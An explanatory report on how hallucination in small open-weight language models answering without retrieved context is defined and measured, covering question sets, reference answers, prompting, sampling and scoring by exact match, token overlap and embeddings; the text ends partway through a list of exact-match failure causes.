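# Hallucination in small language models answering without retrieved context: how it is measured and what forms it takes

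## Closed-book questions, small models and what counts as a hallucination

A hallucination usually means a fluent but false statement that a language model presents as fact. Models of every size hallucinate, but small models that anyone can download are good ones to study because they tend to hold fewer facts and people often run them without a search engine or document store. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) put 300 questions to three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and their human annotator found a hallucination in 38 to 51 percent of the answers, depending on the model. They built the sample to audit labelling methods, so the figures don't estimate how often such models hallucinate in general. The figures also depend on what the annotator counted as a hallucination, and researchers disagree about what should count.

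### Answering from the parameters

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is, given the text so far. It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating the computation. The computation uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which start at arbitrary values. During training, an algorithm runs through an enormous body of text and at each step adjusts these numbers slightly to raise the probability of the token that came next. Nobody enters facts into the model, but if the training text often has "Paris" after "the capital of France is", the adjustments make "Paris" more probable in that position. The model contains the fact only in that sense, with no entry to look up and no record of where the fact came from.

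Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, tested how well a model can answer questions from what is stored in its parameters. They trained T5, a family of Google models, further to answer questions without the documents that came with each dataset. They called the task closed-book question answering, after exams that students take from memory; in the open-book version, a system may search a collection of documents. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz-league questions, the version with 220 million parameters scored 29.1 percent and the one with 11 billion scored 50.1 percent. They also remarked that the model "hallucinates realistic-looking answers when it is unsure".

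*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) reports the converse experiment, comparing small models trained on anonymised text with models trained on the ordinary version. On LAMA, a test of factual recall, a model with 1 billion parameters scored 34.5 percent when trained on ordinary text and 3.7 percent when trained on anonymised text. With 3 billion parameters, the scores were 40.3 and 3.8 percent. The extra parameters helped only when the training text contained facts to learn. Closed-book (or no-context) answering means answering from the parameters alone, without documents, search or tools.

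### Small, open, and tuned to converse

No fixed parameter count separates small models from large ones. *A Survey on Collaborative Mechanisms Between Large and Small Language Models* (2025) sets the upper limit at a few hundred million parameters, while Sood and Savelka (2026), in *Punching Above Their Weight*, cite work that sets it at roughly 30 billion, so two papers on "small" models may cover models that differ in size by a factor of a hundred. Most definitions are ultimately based on hardware. Each parameter takes two bytes at the usual 16-bit precision. Sood and Savelka's table shows that a Llama model with 3 billion parameters needs 6.4 gigabytes for its weights and one with 8 billion needs 16.1, while the recent phones they list have between 8 and 16 gigabytes of memory in total. Storing the weights at 8 bits halves the memory they need.

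*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and responds fast enough to be practical for one user. In 2025, that included most models below 10 billion parameters. In this report, a small model has up to about 10 billion parameters and open weights, meaning that the developer has published the weights for anyone to download and run. Many developers who publish weights do not publish their training data.

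People run such models partly to save money. The same position paper, which argues for small models, estimates that serving a model with 7 billion parameters takes a tenth to a thirtieth of the resources needed for one with 70 to 175 billion, counting response time, energy and computation. Privacy is another motive, since questions can stay on the user's laptop instead of going to a company's server. A local model also works without an internet connection. *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2025) proposes running models on smartphones to teach physics in underdeveloped regions. A student there who asks for a physical constant while offline gets a closed-book answer, unless the phone also has a reference work on it.

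The distinction between base and instruction-tuned models also affects what counts as an answer. Training on raw text yields a base model, which Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, describe as a completion machine, meaning that it continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, a base model may continue with more questions, because its training text may contain lists of questions (*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, 2025). Developers therefore train the model further on pairs of instructions and suitable responses, with markers to show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. They often also train it on human preferences between responses. The result is an instruction-tuned model, the kind that most people use as a chatbot.

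### Conflict with the world and conflict with a text

The term hallucination came into the field through machine translation. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), it first meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence, and summarisation researchers then applied it to any statement that the source document did not support, even a true one. In an example from *FaithBench* (2024), if a passage states that water has a smell, a summary stating that water is odourless is a hallucination in this older sense, even though it is factually correct. Once people began asking models questions without providing a document, the word also came to cover statements that conflict with facts about the world. Huang and colleagues call the two kinds faithfulness hallucination and factuality hallucination.

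A closed-book answer can be false even though there is no supplied document for it to be unfaithful to. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and answers Haruki Murakami, when the winner was Jon Fosse. Their general definition has a reference world, which determines what is true, and a view, which is the part of that world available to the model while it answers. A truth function T labels each claim c in the answer to a question x as true, false or unknown, and the answer contains a hallucination if T(x, c) is false for at least one claim. In the Nobel example the view is empty, but the answer is still a hallucination because it is false according to the prize records.

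Even without retrieved context, some errors can be checked against the question itself. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials. Huang and colleagues also count ignored instructions and self-contradiction as failures of faithfulness. Those can happen closed-book too, though they are weak evidence of which facts a model holds.

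### Five replies to one question

A single question can illustrate the verdicts. It comes from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of 6,000 specialist questions that models must answer without context or tools. The question asks for the higher heating value of coal coke made from bituminous coal, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. Coke is the hard, carbon-rich fuel left after baking coal without air. A Btu is the heat that warms a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit, and a short ton is 2,000 pounds. The reference answer, the one counted as correct, is 24.8.

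| Reply | Verdict | Contains a false claim? | Gives the figure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "24.8" | Correct | No | Yes |
| "25" | Partly correct | No | Only rounded |
| "28.0" | Wrong | Yes | No |
| "I'm not certain" | Abstention | No | No, and admits it |
| "It varies with the coal used" | Generic answer | No | No, without admitting it |

The first four verdicts come from Jackson and colleagues, who use "partly correct" for an answer that is accurate and nearly complete but at the wrong level of detail. An abstention is a reply that gives no answer. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes abstention as trading quantity for quality, since a model that declines the questions it would probably get wrong answers fewer questions but gets a larger share of them right. Jackson and colleagues encourage this trade by telling the model that admitting ignorance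 is better than giving a wrong answer.

The fifth reply is harder to classify. It says nothing false, since the properties of coke do depend on the coal, but it does not give the heating value the question asked for. It differs from a partly correct answer in degree. *InFact* (2025) points out that "Where was Barack Obama born?" has several true answers, such as a named hospital, Honolulu and the United States. A true answer can be too vague to be useful, and how specific it needs to be depends on what the person wanted to know. "It varies" is far too vague, because it gives no range for the heating value.

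Many scoring schemes have no label for a reply such as "it varies". Jackson and colleagues use four labels, and the grader has to force the reply into one of them. It is not "nearly complete", it does not contradict the correct answer of 24.8, and the label for unanswered questions covers only refusals and admissions of ignorance. Valjakka and colleagues tell annotators to count a vague or non-committal answer as a hallucination only if it contradicts the reference or includes a specific false detail. *HalluScore* (2026) also does not count cautious answers as hallucinations, but it does count phrases such as "many people believe" as factual hallucination. If the only labels are "hallucinated" and "not hallucinated", "it varies" gets the same label as "24.8", but if they are "right" and "wrong", it gets the same label as the incorrect "28.0". A model that gave this reply to every question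 would have no hallucinations under the first scheme and no right answers under the second.

### Why fluency is no guide

Jackson and colleagues give "28.0 million Btu per short ton" as a sample wrong answer. It has the unit and single decimal place the question asked for, while the partly correct "25" ignores the requested format but is much closer to the truth. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that current models are fluent by default, so nearly every output sounds plausible and plausibility cannot be used to identify the false ones.

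Asking a model the same question several times can reveal a hallucination that a single reply would not. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a model far above the small range, for Kalai's date of birth, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three dates were wrong, but any one of them alone would have looked like a correct answer.

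Asking a model for its reasons does not necessarily help the reader. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model answers that the Earth is closest to the Sun "during the summer". The correct date is in early January, which is winter in the northern hemisphere. When prompted to reason step by step, the model writes some lines about the Earth's orbit and reaches the same wrong answer. An automatic detector scored the bare answer as a likely hallucination but gave the answer with reasoning only a middling score.

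Human readers do no better on some material. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants who saw answers without explanations or sources agreed with 78.2 percent of the wrong ones and 67.2 percent of the correct ones. The researchers deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong and warn against generalising from the gap, so it isn't evidence that people prefer false answers. It does seem safe to conclude that the text of a wrong answer often gives no sign that it is wrong.

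### Which wrong answers count

Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, define hallucination broadly, as content that is incorrect, contradictory or fabricated. Kim and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a wrong answer counts only if it expresses no uncertainty, because "I'm not sure, but maybe 28.0" at least prompts the reader to check. They audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that 35 percent defined it as confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 agreed that hallucination and uncertainty should be kept separate, and 4 reported having done so in their own work.

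Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection, based on where the error comes from. In *HalluLens*, they define a closed-book answer as a hallucination if it is inconsistent with the model's training data, whether or not it is factually correct. If a model with training data up to September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics host, its answer is out of date, because the Paris games have since taken place, but it is not a hallucination. A description of a Hong Kong bookstore that never existed is a hallucination. They argue that the two errors need different remedies, since teaching a model to abstain prevents invention but adds no knowledge, whereas supplying documents can correct outdated facts.

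That distinction is sensible, but outsiders cannot apply it to most small models. They would have to check whether any page in the training data gave 28.0 as the heating value of coke, and developers have seldom published that data. Bang and colleagues themselves have to assume that it includes Wikipedia. Sometimes the answer alone shows whether it is an invention or a mere error. Huang and colleagues contrast a contradiction of known fact (Edison developed the first practical telephone) with a fabrication (the Eiffel Tower drove the "Parisian tiger" to extinction). A number like 28.0 cannot be classified this way, because it contradicts the reference and the model may also have invented it.

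This report defines a hallucination as an answer given as fact that conflicts with the reference answer or invents something that does not exist. By this definition, "28.0" is a hallucination, but "25", "I'm not certain" and "It varies with the coal used" are not. A drawback is that the stale Tokyo answer also counts as a hallucination, as does a correct reply when the answer key is wrong.

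## How a no-context test is built

To build a no-context test, researchers collect questions, settle on a reference answer for each, choose the instructions that accompany the questions, and run the model. The choices made at each step can change a small model's score even when the model itself is unchanged. The choice of questions probably matters most. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) reports that a 1-billion-parameter model scored 39.8 percent on one widely used question set and 2.2 percent on another.

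### Questions people had already asked

Researchers built some of the older sets to test reading comprehension, with a document for each question, and closed-book testers leave the documents out.

Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues built *Natural Questions* from queries that several people had typed into Google within a short period. They kept queries of at least eight words that looked like questions and had a Wikipedia page among the top five results. An annotator threw out the bad questions, marked the passage containing the answer and then, if possible, marked the few words that answered the question. Only 36 percent of the questions got a short answer or a yes or no. The team used real queries because in some earlier sets annotators wrote questions after reading the answer and often borrowed its wording. But real queries can be loosely worded. For example, "how far is chardon ohio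 from cleveland ohio" matched the filters but has one answer by road and another in a straight line.

*TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) contains about 95,000 questions and answers from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. Quiz questions often include more clues than necessary. One asks who became president of the Mormons in 1844, organised their settlement in Utah and founded Salt Lake City. The last clue alone is enough to identify Brigham Young.

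Natural Questions is mostly about well-known subjects, so *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA to cover obscure ones too. Its roughly 14,000 questions come from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples of subject, relationship and object. The researchers chose 16 relationship types, such as occupation and director, and wrote a question template for each. Any object that Wikidata lists for the subject and relationship in a question counts as correct, so a person with two listed occupations has two right answers. The researchers measured popularity by monthly Wikipedia page views. One weakness of the design is that a model can guess some answers. A person's name may hint at their nationality, and a model that answers "red" to every question about a colour will sometimes be right.

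### Questions written to be hard

By 2024, the older sets had become too easy to show differences between the leading models, a problem known as saturation. To address this, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions written by human annotators. Annotators tested each draft question on four OpenAI models and could keep it only if at least one model got it wrong. For most of the project all four were versions of GPT-4, but towards the end the researchers replaced one with GPT-3.5 to make the questions slightly easier and somewhat useful for measuring smaller models.

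To reduce ambiguity, annotators also had to ask "which city" or "which company" instead of "where", and choose questions whose answers could not change over time. A second annotator then answered each question without seeing the first answer. A question was kept only if the two answers agreed and the sources came from at least two websites.

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found the original SimpleQA set repetitive and lopsided. It had 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, and about a third of its answers were dates. They allowed only one question per source page, which left 3,095, and removing near-duplicates left 2,664. Dropping questions whose source pages came from publishers with controls on AI companies' use of their content left 1,855. Balancing the topics and answer types reduced the set to 1,218, and removing questions with conflicting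 sources left 1,073. This cleaning made the test easier, so they also removed 73 questions that three leading models all answered correctly, which left 1,000.

The questions in *SimpleQA Verified* still cover facts that annotators happened to look up. The closed-book part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) instead uses questions that reflect the interests of many users, again filtered for difficulty. Wikipedia must support every answer, so the fact was probably in the model's training data.

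### AA-Omniscience

One question in SimpleQA is when a Carrie Underwood album was certified gold. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions closer to people's work. The 6,000 questions in their benchmark, AA-Omniscience, cover 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. These fields account for 44 percent of US wages. They also list 89 sub-topics, including taxation and Python data libraries.

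An automated system based on OpenAI's GPT-5 writes the questions from authoritative and mostly recent publications, then revises or discards them. People review the output. Each question should have one short, exact answer that an expert could know without having read that particular source. The system also tests the questions on models from many leading laboratories, which helps keep the set difficult.

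Jackson and colleagues give examples of questions the system revised or discarded. "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the system narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. A question about the error that "the example of super.prop" throws makes no sense without the page containing the example, so the system changed it to one about the type of JavaScript error that results from using the delete operator on super.prop. The system discarded a question about how much the Bingham Canyon mine would produce at a copper price of 70 cents per pound because it was too ambiguous to repair. It also discarded one about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because that is a fact about the source rather than about Python.

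Having GPT-5 write the questions makes it easy to add topics and replace old questions. But Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that its phrasing may favour models from the same family. They also acknowledge that all the questions are in English and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries.

Jackson and colleagues have published 600 of the questions, chosen so that models score about the same on them as on the full set. The public set averages 100 questions per domain and 14 per topic. A single answer therefore moves a topic's score by 7 percentage points, and they advise against using the public set to compare domains or topics.

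| Question set | Questions | Origin | Problem it was meant to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | About 323,000 | Google searches | Questions written by people who had just read the answer |
| TriviaQA | About 95,000 | Quiz websites | Questions too close to the wording of a passage |
| PopQA | About 14,000 | Wikidata and templates | Too few obscure subjects |
| SimpleQA | 4,326 | Human annotators | Saturation and ambiguous questions |
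| SimpleQA Verified | 1,000 | Selection from SimpleQA | Bad references, repetition and topic imbalance |
| AA-Omniscience | 6,000 | GPT-5, from specialist sources | Trivia bias and rewards for guessing |

### What a score near zero can show

The older sets are not saturated for small models. The Gemma 3 results, in percent correct, make this clear:

| Parameters | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SimpleQA |
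|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 39.8 | 9.5 | 2.2 |
| 4 billion | 65.8 | 20.0 | 4.0 |
| 27 billion | 85.5 | 36.1 | 10.0 |

The columns are not strictly comparable, because Google DeepMind tested base models with five worked examples on the first two sets and instruction-tuned models with no examples on SimpleQA. But the gap is too large to be due to the prompt alone. Filtering questions for difficulty tends to remove the facts that strong models know, which are largely the well-known facts that a small model is most likely to know too.

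Scores this low make it hard to rank small models by accuracy. A score of 2.2 percent on SimpleQA is about 95 correct answers. On a set of 1,000 questions, the same rate would give 22. The standard error would be √(0.022 × 0.978 / 1000), or about 0.46 percentage points, so the 95 percent confidence interval would run from roughly 1.3 to 3.1 percent, too wide to distinguish many pairs of small models.

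A hard test is more useful for finding out what a model does when it doesn't know the answer, because it has more questions the model can't answer. On SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini answered 8.6 percent of the questions correctly and Claude 3 Haiku 5.1 percent, but GPT-4o-mini declined to answer only 0.9 percent while Haiku declined 75.3 percent. Both are commercial models, but small open models can differ in the same way. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave a matching description for 38.8 percent of the entities they were asked about. Llama hallucinated on 30.0 percent of all questions and Gemma on 58.7 percent, mainly because Llama abstained more often.

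*Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centric models, uses SimpleQA Verified in this way and plots abstention against knowledge. All six Jais models usually abstained when they could not answer correctly, while most of the other open models answered anyway. However, a model may behave differently on ordinary questions than on obscure ones, so measuring how often a small model misleads its users also requires an easier set of questions.

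### Faulty references and leaked questions

Wei and colleagues checked SimpleQA by having a third annotator answer 1,000 of its questions. The automatic grader marked 56 of the answers wrong. On inspection, 15 of these were the grader's mistakes and 13 were the annotator's. The other 28, or 2.8 percent of the 1,000 questions, came from defects in the questions or references. For example, reputable sources gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve, and John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce had appeared at the same exhibition in two different years.

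An error rate of about 3 percent would mean that some 130 SimpleQA questions are defective, more than the smallest Gemma 3 model answered correctly. These defects probably have little effect on that model's score, because a model that answers so few questions correctly would seldom give the valid alternative answer either.

Haas and colleagues removed a larger share. They dropped 145 of the 1,218 questions left when they began comparing sources, or 12 percent, for ambiguity or conflicting answers. Their criteria were different, but their earlier filtering may also have contributed. It favoured questions that three strong models all got wrong, and models can be marked wrong because the reference answer is wrong. Filtering for difficulty can therefore raise the share of questions with wrong reference answers, so the checking needs to come afterwards, as theirs did.

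They also replaced many exact numbers with ranges. The original reference answer for the number of UN Volunteers serving in 2019 was 8,282. The new one accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365, so a reply of 8,333 is now marked correct. Rewriting the numerical reference answers raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions.

Questions with several valid answers are hard to score in the older sets. For "Who are the members of the Beatles?", Roberts and colleagues describe one scoring rule that accepts "Ringo Starr" alone and another that requires every name given by at least one annotator. Annotators also made mistakes. Kwiatkowski and colleagues estimate that 84 percent of the short answers in Natural Questions are correct. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a reply that matches no listed answer may still be valid, so a failed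 match does not by itself establish a hallucination.

Reference answers also go out of date. If the key still lists last year's office-holder, a model with newer training data is marked wrong for a correct answer. Wei and colleagues dealt with this by making questions more specific, for instance by asking about a character's partner in season 13 of *Grey's Anatomy* rather than just her partner. *The FACTS Leaderboard* accepts only questions that state the date or ask about facts that do not change.

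Leakage is the opposite problem, since it makes a model look better than it is. A closed-book test needs the facts to be in the training data, but if the test question and its reference answer appear there together, the model may reproduce the answer without being able to answer the same question in other words. TriviaQA is an obvious candidate for leakage because its questions came from public websites. Google DeepMind removed test sets from Gemma 3's training data but warns that a risk of contamination always remains. People without access to that data can rarely check whether it contains test questions.

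Jackson and colleagues keep 90 percent of their questions private for this reason. Models at first scored about the same on the public and full sets, so a much better score on the public questions by a later model would suggest that it had trained on them. *PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids leakage in part of its test by using news and paper abstracts from after most of the models' training data ended. Those facts are not in the training data, so the questions test whether a model recognises that it lacks the answer.

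### What the prompt allows

The AA-Omniscience prompt names the topic, asks for only the answer, invites the model to admit when it doesn't know, and lets it reply that it needs more context or tools. If a prompt doesn't allow abstaining, a model that guesses may only be following the instruction to answer. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* uses both kinds of prompt with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. One asks for a single entity, as concisely as possible, and the other also tells the model to reply "I don't know" if it is uncertain.

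*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) measured how well three OpenAI models followed an instruction to abstain when they had no evidence. The researchers used 100 items from TruthfulQA, a set based on common misconceptions, and supplied no context. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstained on all 100, but GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on only 62. The scoring counted any answer as a failure, even a true one, so these figures measure instruction-following more than honesty about knowledge. On a different set of items, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also abstained 10 percent of the time when an answer was available. A small open model might ignore the instruction, as GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes did, or apply it too widely. Running the same questions with and without the instruction would show which.

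Worked examples are question-and-answer pairs placed before the real question. They matter most for base models, which need to see what an answer looks like. The PopQA researchers gave their open models 15 examples each, in a plain "Q:" and "A:" format, and found that more elaborate instructions did not help enough to justify using them. In *PRISM*, which also tests reasoning and instruction-following, Wu and colleagues found that giving no examples was slightly worse than giving one, and that the number made little difference to their conclusions. But examples that all end in a confident answer may also lead a base model never to abstain.

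An instruction-tuned model also needs the turn markers used in its training. Gemma 3 needs another marker at the start of the whole text, which has to be inserted as a single token because typing out its name produces different tokens. Without these markers, the input differs from what the model was trained on, and a tester may mistake errors caused by formatting for a lack of knowledge.

Subramanian, Gungor and Elango (2026), in *Models for minimalist RAG*, show how much answer format can distort a small model's score, though they supplied passages with the questions. TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, scored 60 percent on TriviaQA and zero on FEVER, a test of judging whether claims are true. Scoring required an exact match, and they attribute the zero to a failure to follow instructions. Some of the small models repeated the passage or echoed the answer options. A score of zero is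 therefore a good reason to read the replies before drawing conclusions about what a model knows.

### Generating the reply

Temperature controls how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities. At temperature 0, it always takes the most probable token. At a higher temperature T, it raises each probability to the power 1/T, rescales the results to add up to one, and draws a token at random using these new probabilities.

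Suppose a question has four possible one-token answers, and the model gives the right one a probability of 40 percent and the other three 20 percent each. At temperature 0, the model is always right. At 0.5 it is right 57 percent of the time, and at 1 it is right 40 percent of the time. But if a wrong answer has a probability of 40 percent and the right one has 20 percent, the model is always wrong at temperature 0 and right 20 percent of the time at temperature 1. So a higher temperature can make a right answer more or less likely, and a single reply is not enough to tell which.

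Wu and colleagues tested five temperatures from 0 to 0.8. For their closed-ended knowledge and instruction tasks, the highest worked best, combined with a rule that limited sampling to the most probable tokens making up 80 percent of the total probability. They used a model with 32 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the best setting for one with 1 billion. The randomness from sampling largely averages out over a large test. When Jackson and colleagues repeated AA-Omniscience ten times with a sample of models, the overall index barely changed.

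Testers also cap the length of the reply. This does little harm when the answer is a name, but some prompts ask the model to reason first and then put its final answer in a marked box. A model that reaches the cap while still reasoning gives no answer to grade. AA-Omniscience's grading instructions treat an empty response as not attempted, so a model that was cut off could appear to have abstained. A scheme that grades replies only as right or wrong would count the same reply as an error. Testers can distinguish cut-off replies from real abstentions and errors by recording how many replies hit the cap.

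The model people run may differ slightly from the one researchers tested. Many users compress the weights to 4 bits each, which leaves only 16 possible values per stored number, usually with a scale factor shared by a group of weights. For Gemma 3, this reduces the 1-billion-parameter model from 2.0 to 0.5 gigabytes and the 4-billion-parameter model from 8.0 to 2.6. Google DeepMind trained its compressed versions for about 5,000 further steps to reproduce the probabilities of the originals, but someone who compresses a model at home may skip that step. Rounding the weights shifts the probabilities, which can change the reply when two answers were nearly tied. A closed-book score for the 16-bit model should therefore not replace a test of the 4-bit version.

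## Comparing answers with references by wording and by embedding

Most research teams can't read every reply to a test of several thousand questions. The cheapest alternative is a program that compares each reply with the reference answer. It can count the words they share, or turn both into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and measure how close the lists are. Both methods measure how much the reply resembles the reference, and a true reply may resemble it less than a false one.

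For example, suppose the answer key for the coke question from AA-Omniscience gives the heating value with its unit, as "24.8 million Btu per short ton".

### Counting shared words

Exact match is the strictest measure. The program first normalises the reply and the reference answers. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that converts both to lower case and deletes punctuation and articles. The reply counts as correct only if it is then identical to one of the reference answers, so "It is about 24.8" fails. Normalising can also make a wrong reply count as correct. If the program deletes decimal points along with other punctuation, 24.8 becomes 248, and "248 million Btu per short ton" is an exact match despite being ten times too high.

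Containment is looser, since the reference only has to appear somewhere in the reply. A plain character search is too loose, because it finds "Iran" inside "Tirana". *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) therefore requires the reference to appear as a complete word or phrase. The models in that experiment rarely gave the short answer alone, so exact match would have marked most of their correct replies wrong. *Not One Belief* (2026) also accepts a reply that appears inside the reference. Under that rule, a bare "24.8" matches the longer answer in the key, but "short ton" would match too.

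Token F1 gives partial credit. It treats each text as a bag of tokens, in this case words, and ignores their order. If the reply has a tokens, the reference has r, and they share m, then:

- precision P = m / a
- recall R = m / r
- F1 = 2PR / (P + R), which simplifies to 2m / (a + r)

The reference "24.8 million Btu per short ton" has six tokens. The wrong answer "28.0 million Btu per short ton" also has six and shares five of them, so its precision and recall are both 5/6 and its F1 is 0.83. The right answer "It is about 24.8" has four tokens and shares one, so its precision is 1/4, its recall is 1/6 and its F1 is 0.20. The wrong answer scores four times as high because every token has the same weight and five of the six reference tokens only restate the unit. If the reference were just "24.8", the wrong answer would score 0 and the right one 0.40.

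ROUGE-L, which comes from summarisation research, accounts for word order. It replaces m with the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between. The rest of the calculation is the same.

| Reply | Right? | Contains "24.8"? | Token F1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Per short ton, 24.8 million Btu" | Yes | Yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
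| "24.8" | Yes | Yes | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| "It is about 24.8" | Yes | Yes | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| "12,400 Btu per pound" | Yes, in other units | No | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| "28.0 million Btu per short ton" | No | No | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| "It varies with the coal used" | Gives no figure | No | 0 | 0 |

Some measures also penalize short replies. *CLAG* (2026), a paper on memory for small-model agents, uses BLEU-1, which multiplies precision by exp(1 − r/a) when the reply's length, a, is no greater than the reference's length, r. The bare "24.8" has perfect precision but a BLEU-1 of e⁻⁵, or 0.007, while "28.0 million Btu per short ton" again gets 0.83.

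Classifying replies by these scores requires a threshold. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of hallucination detection, follows earlier work in counting a reply as correct if its ROUGE-L is at least 0.3. By that rule, "28.0 million Btu per short ton" is correct and "It is about 24.8" is a hallucination. The rule also often rejects correct answers written as complete sentences. If the reference is one word, a correct reply of n words scores 2/(n + 1), which falls below 0.3 once the reply reaches six words. In one of the paper's examples, the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and the reference is "1813". A twelve-word reply that names the book, its author and the year scores 0.15. In another example, the wrong answer "23 episodes" counts as correct because it scores 0.50 against the reference "24 episodes".

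### Comparing vectors

Word counting gives no credit for synonyms. *The Illusion of Progress* mentions a question about what a topographic map shows, where the reference is "relief" and the reply "elevation" scores 0. Embedding measures are meant to fix this. An embedding model converts a text into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and its developers train it to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. The usual way to compare two vectors u and v is cosine similarity:

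cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator is the dot product, found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. The denominator is the product of their lengths. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. For sentence embeddings, the program computes one vector for the whole reply and one for the whole reference, then takes their cosine.

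BERTScore uses a language model to compute a vector for each token, taking the surrounding words into account. For each token in the reply, the program finds the highest cosine similarity with any token in the reference. It averages these values to get the precision, does the same for each token in the reference to get the recall, and combines the two as in token F1. "Elevation" can now get credit for "relief", but "28.0" also gets credit for "24.8", since both are numbers in the same position. If the five shared words matched at 1.0 and the two numbers at 0.8, the wrong answer would score 5.8/6, or 0.97.

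A single sentence vector has a related problem, because one word contributes little to a vector that summarises the whole text. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence saying that additional funding may be available for a grant programme. Adding "not" before "be available" produced a sentence whose cosine similarity to the original was 0.98, while two sentences that agreed but differed by two words scored only 0.96. This is one example, not an experiment, but *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reviews earlier studies in which embedding models still had trouble with negation after extra training on negated sentences. Changing one name in a long reply would probably also leave the similarity high.

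*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested numbers more systematically, using 1,000 financial questions, each with two candidate answers that differed only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", one answer gave Alice a 20 percent stake and the other gave her 5 percent. A model was correct if the question's vector was closer to that of the right answer. Average accuracy across 13 embedding models was 54 percent, where guessing would give 50. The task is harder than comparing a reply with a reference, because the model has to represent that 20 is more than 15, not just that two numbers differ. Still, the result suggests that the number has little influence on the vector.

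*Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) compares measurements such as "5 meters" and "8 meters" without a surrounding sentence. In two widely used models, 2.5 metres was more similar to 7.5 metres than to 3 metres, apparently because 2.5 and 7.5 share a decimal point and a final 5. The paper also tests how often similarity ranks pairs of measurements in the right order. The 24 models averaged 68 percent and the best reached 75, where guessing would give 50. Newer and larger models were not clearly better. Conversion between units was also unreliable, so a correct reply of "12,400 Btu per pound" may still score poorly against a reference in other units.

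### How much exact match missed in 2023

Kamalloo and colleagues measured how far exact match understates accuracy. They drew 301 questions at random from NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions without the passages, and collected 1,490 different answers from 12 systems. Two annotators judged each answer without knowing which system had produced it, and could search the web for evidence. A third annotator settled their 202 disagreements.

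Ten of the systems used passages from Wikipedia. The other two were closed-book versions of InstructGPT, a commercial OpenAI model, one with no worked examples in the prompt and one with 64. Without examples, InstructGPT scored 12.6 percent by exact match and 71.4 percent by human verdict. With examples, it scored 33.9 and 75.8 percent. The examples appeared to nearly triple its accuracy by exact match, but most of that gain came from wording its answers more like the references. The two measures differed much less for DPR, a system that copies its answer out of a passage, which scored 45.9 percent by exact match and 58.8 percent by human verdict. Averaged over all 12 systems, accuracy was 24 percentage points higher by human verdict than by exact match.

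The ranking also changed. InstructGPT with examples was second from last by exact match but first by human judgment. The error in exact match depended on how each system phrased its answers, so it distorted comparisons between systems.

The annotators accepted 493 answers that exact match had rejected. Kamalloo and colleagues sorted them by cause:

- About half (50.3 percent) had the same meaning as a reference in different words, such as "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" for "B. R. Ambedkar".
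- Another 20.6 percent answered questions with many valid answers, only some of which were in the key.
- In 15.0 percent, the level of detail differed, as with "1960" and "July 4, 1960".
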